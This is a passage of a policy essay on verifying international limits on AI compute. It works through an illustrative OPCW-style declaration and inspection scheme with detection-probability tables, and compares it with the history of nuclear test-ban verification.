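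*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes a system modelled on the OPCW, with readings from chips, cloud companies' logs, audits and challenge inspections. It argues that the OPCW's combination of checks makes it difficult to keep a chemical weapons programme secret, though Syria's hidden bombs are a reason to doubt that.

### An illustration with 2,000 inference sites

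A simple declaration scheme shows what an OPCW-style body could cover. The numbers in this example are invented unless the text cites a source.

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare every site that has more than 500 H100-equivalents and runs inference. The operator reports the location, the owner, the number and type of chips, the models it runs, and a range for the chip-hours it uses for inference. It also reports how many customers rent more than a set amount of compute, but not their names or requests. A national authority checks the figures and sends them to the treaty body.

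The body receives declarations for 2,000 sites and can make 200 visits a year, as many as the OPCW made to industry in 2024. The 100 largest sites also keep continuous sealed records, as in Cankaya's design, and inspectors re-run random samples from the records. Inspectors visit these sites mainly to check the recorders.

| Size class | Sites | Chips at each | Total chips | Share of chips | Visits a year | Continuous records |
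|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 100,000 | 10 million | 51% | 50 | Yes |
| Medium | 400 | 20,000 | 8 million | 41% | 100 | No |
| Small | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1.5 million | 8% | 50 | No |

The large sites' share in the example is close to Epoch AI's central estimate for the 99 sites it tracks.

The body monitors 5 percent of the sites all year round, which covers about half of the declared chips. It makes 150 visits a year to the other 1,900 sites. If each visit lasts a day, inspectors are present on about one in every 4,600 site-days.

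The next table gives the chance that inspectors have an opportunity to find a banned project that runs for 30 days. The middle column assumes surprise visits, because an operator given notice could stop the project. The right-hand column assumes that these sites also keep sealed records for a year, which inspectors read only when they visit.

| Where the project runs | Inspectors see only that day's work | Inspectors can check the past year |
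|---|---|---|
| One medium site | 2.1% | 25% |
| One small site | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| Ten small sites at once | 2.7% | 29% |

Sealed records let each visit cover 365 days instead of 30, which makes it about twelve times as useful. They don't help inspectors recognise a harmful request, so the true chances of detection would be lower in every case.

The result depends heavily on how many chips the dangerous use needs.

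| | Project needs 10,000 chips | Project needs 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a large site's work | 10% | 0.1% |
| Random checks for a 95% chance of finding it there | 29 | About 3,000 |
| Declared sites that could run it alone | 500 | 2,000 |
| Projects of this size that would fit on declared chips without continuous records | 950 | 95,000 |
| Cost of the chips at $30,000 each | $300 million | $3 million |
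| Could it fit at one site too small to declare? | No | Yes |

If a dangerous project needs 10,000 chips, the treaty body could reasonably extend continuous records to the 400 medium sites, which would bring coverage to 92 percent of all declared chips. A cheat could still spread the project over small sites, but would need all the chips at ten of them or some of the chips at many more. If the cheat used undeclared sites, the project would need at least 20. Either way, more owners and staff could notice, and Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and chip tracking to remain useful when a project uses many small clusters.

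If the project needs only 100 chips, it could run on thirteen ordinary eight-chip servers that nobody has to declare, even if all 2,000 sites had recorders. A hundred H200s can hold six copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the operator wouldn't need an AI company's help. Lowering the declaration threshold to 16 chips, as in MIRI's treaty, would bring such a cluster under the rules, along with an unknown but probably very large number of businesses and universities. The ten old chips in Puri's study would still fall below that threshold.

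### How much doubt is acceptable

Governments would have to judge whether the scheme is good enough, because none of these calculations determines that. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in early 1963, when they were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. They needed some on-site inspections because seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Each government based its figure on how much doubt it could accept and how much access it would give to possible spies, not on a scientific calculation. They also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

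Opponents of a full nuclear test ban could also point to technical uncertainty. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would work in practice depended on the rock, the construction and the other signs it would leave. Opponents emphasised the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Daley expects the same argument over compute limits, with some people treating every imaginable way to cheat as proof that verification is impossible.

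More intrusive monitoring could also make agreement harder. To show that a data centre is keeping to the rules, a government may have to reveal how many chips it can mobilise, how reliable they are and which sites do military work. If it withholds data to protect these secrets, the other side grows more suspicious and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis increases both the demand for access and the fear of spying, because it can detect more violations and extract more secrets from the same data. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that let the inspected state check exactly what information left the site, but says it is still a conjecture that this would work against a hostile government.

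Two other analyses from the Uppsala event suggest that politics has influenced verification at least as much as danger has. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their checks, using weights its authors chose. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. START I, a nuclear treaty between two rivals who both wanted strict checks, scored 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) found that nearly 40 percent of 128 arms agreements had no oversight. It counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

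Governments can narrow the technical part of the dispute before they negotiate. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the 1996 test-ban treaty included many of their ideas. Daley thinks AI needs the same kind of joint testing in much shorter cycles, with the results open to revision. The tests could show, for example, how often inspectors would find a 100-chip project at a medium site and what they would learn about the site's other customers. Governments would still have to decide whether a 25 percent chance of finding the project was worth revealing that much about the other customers.
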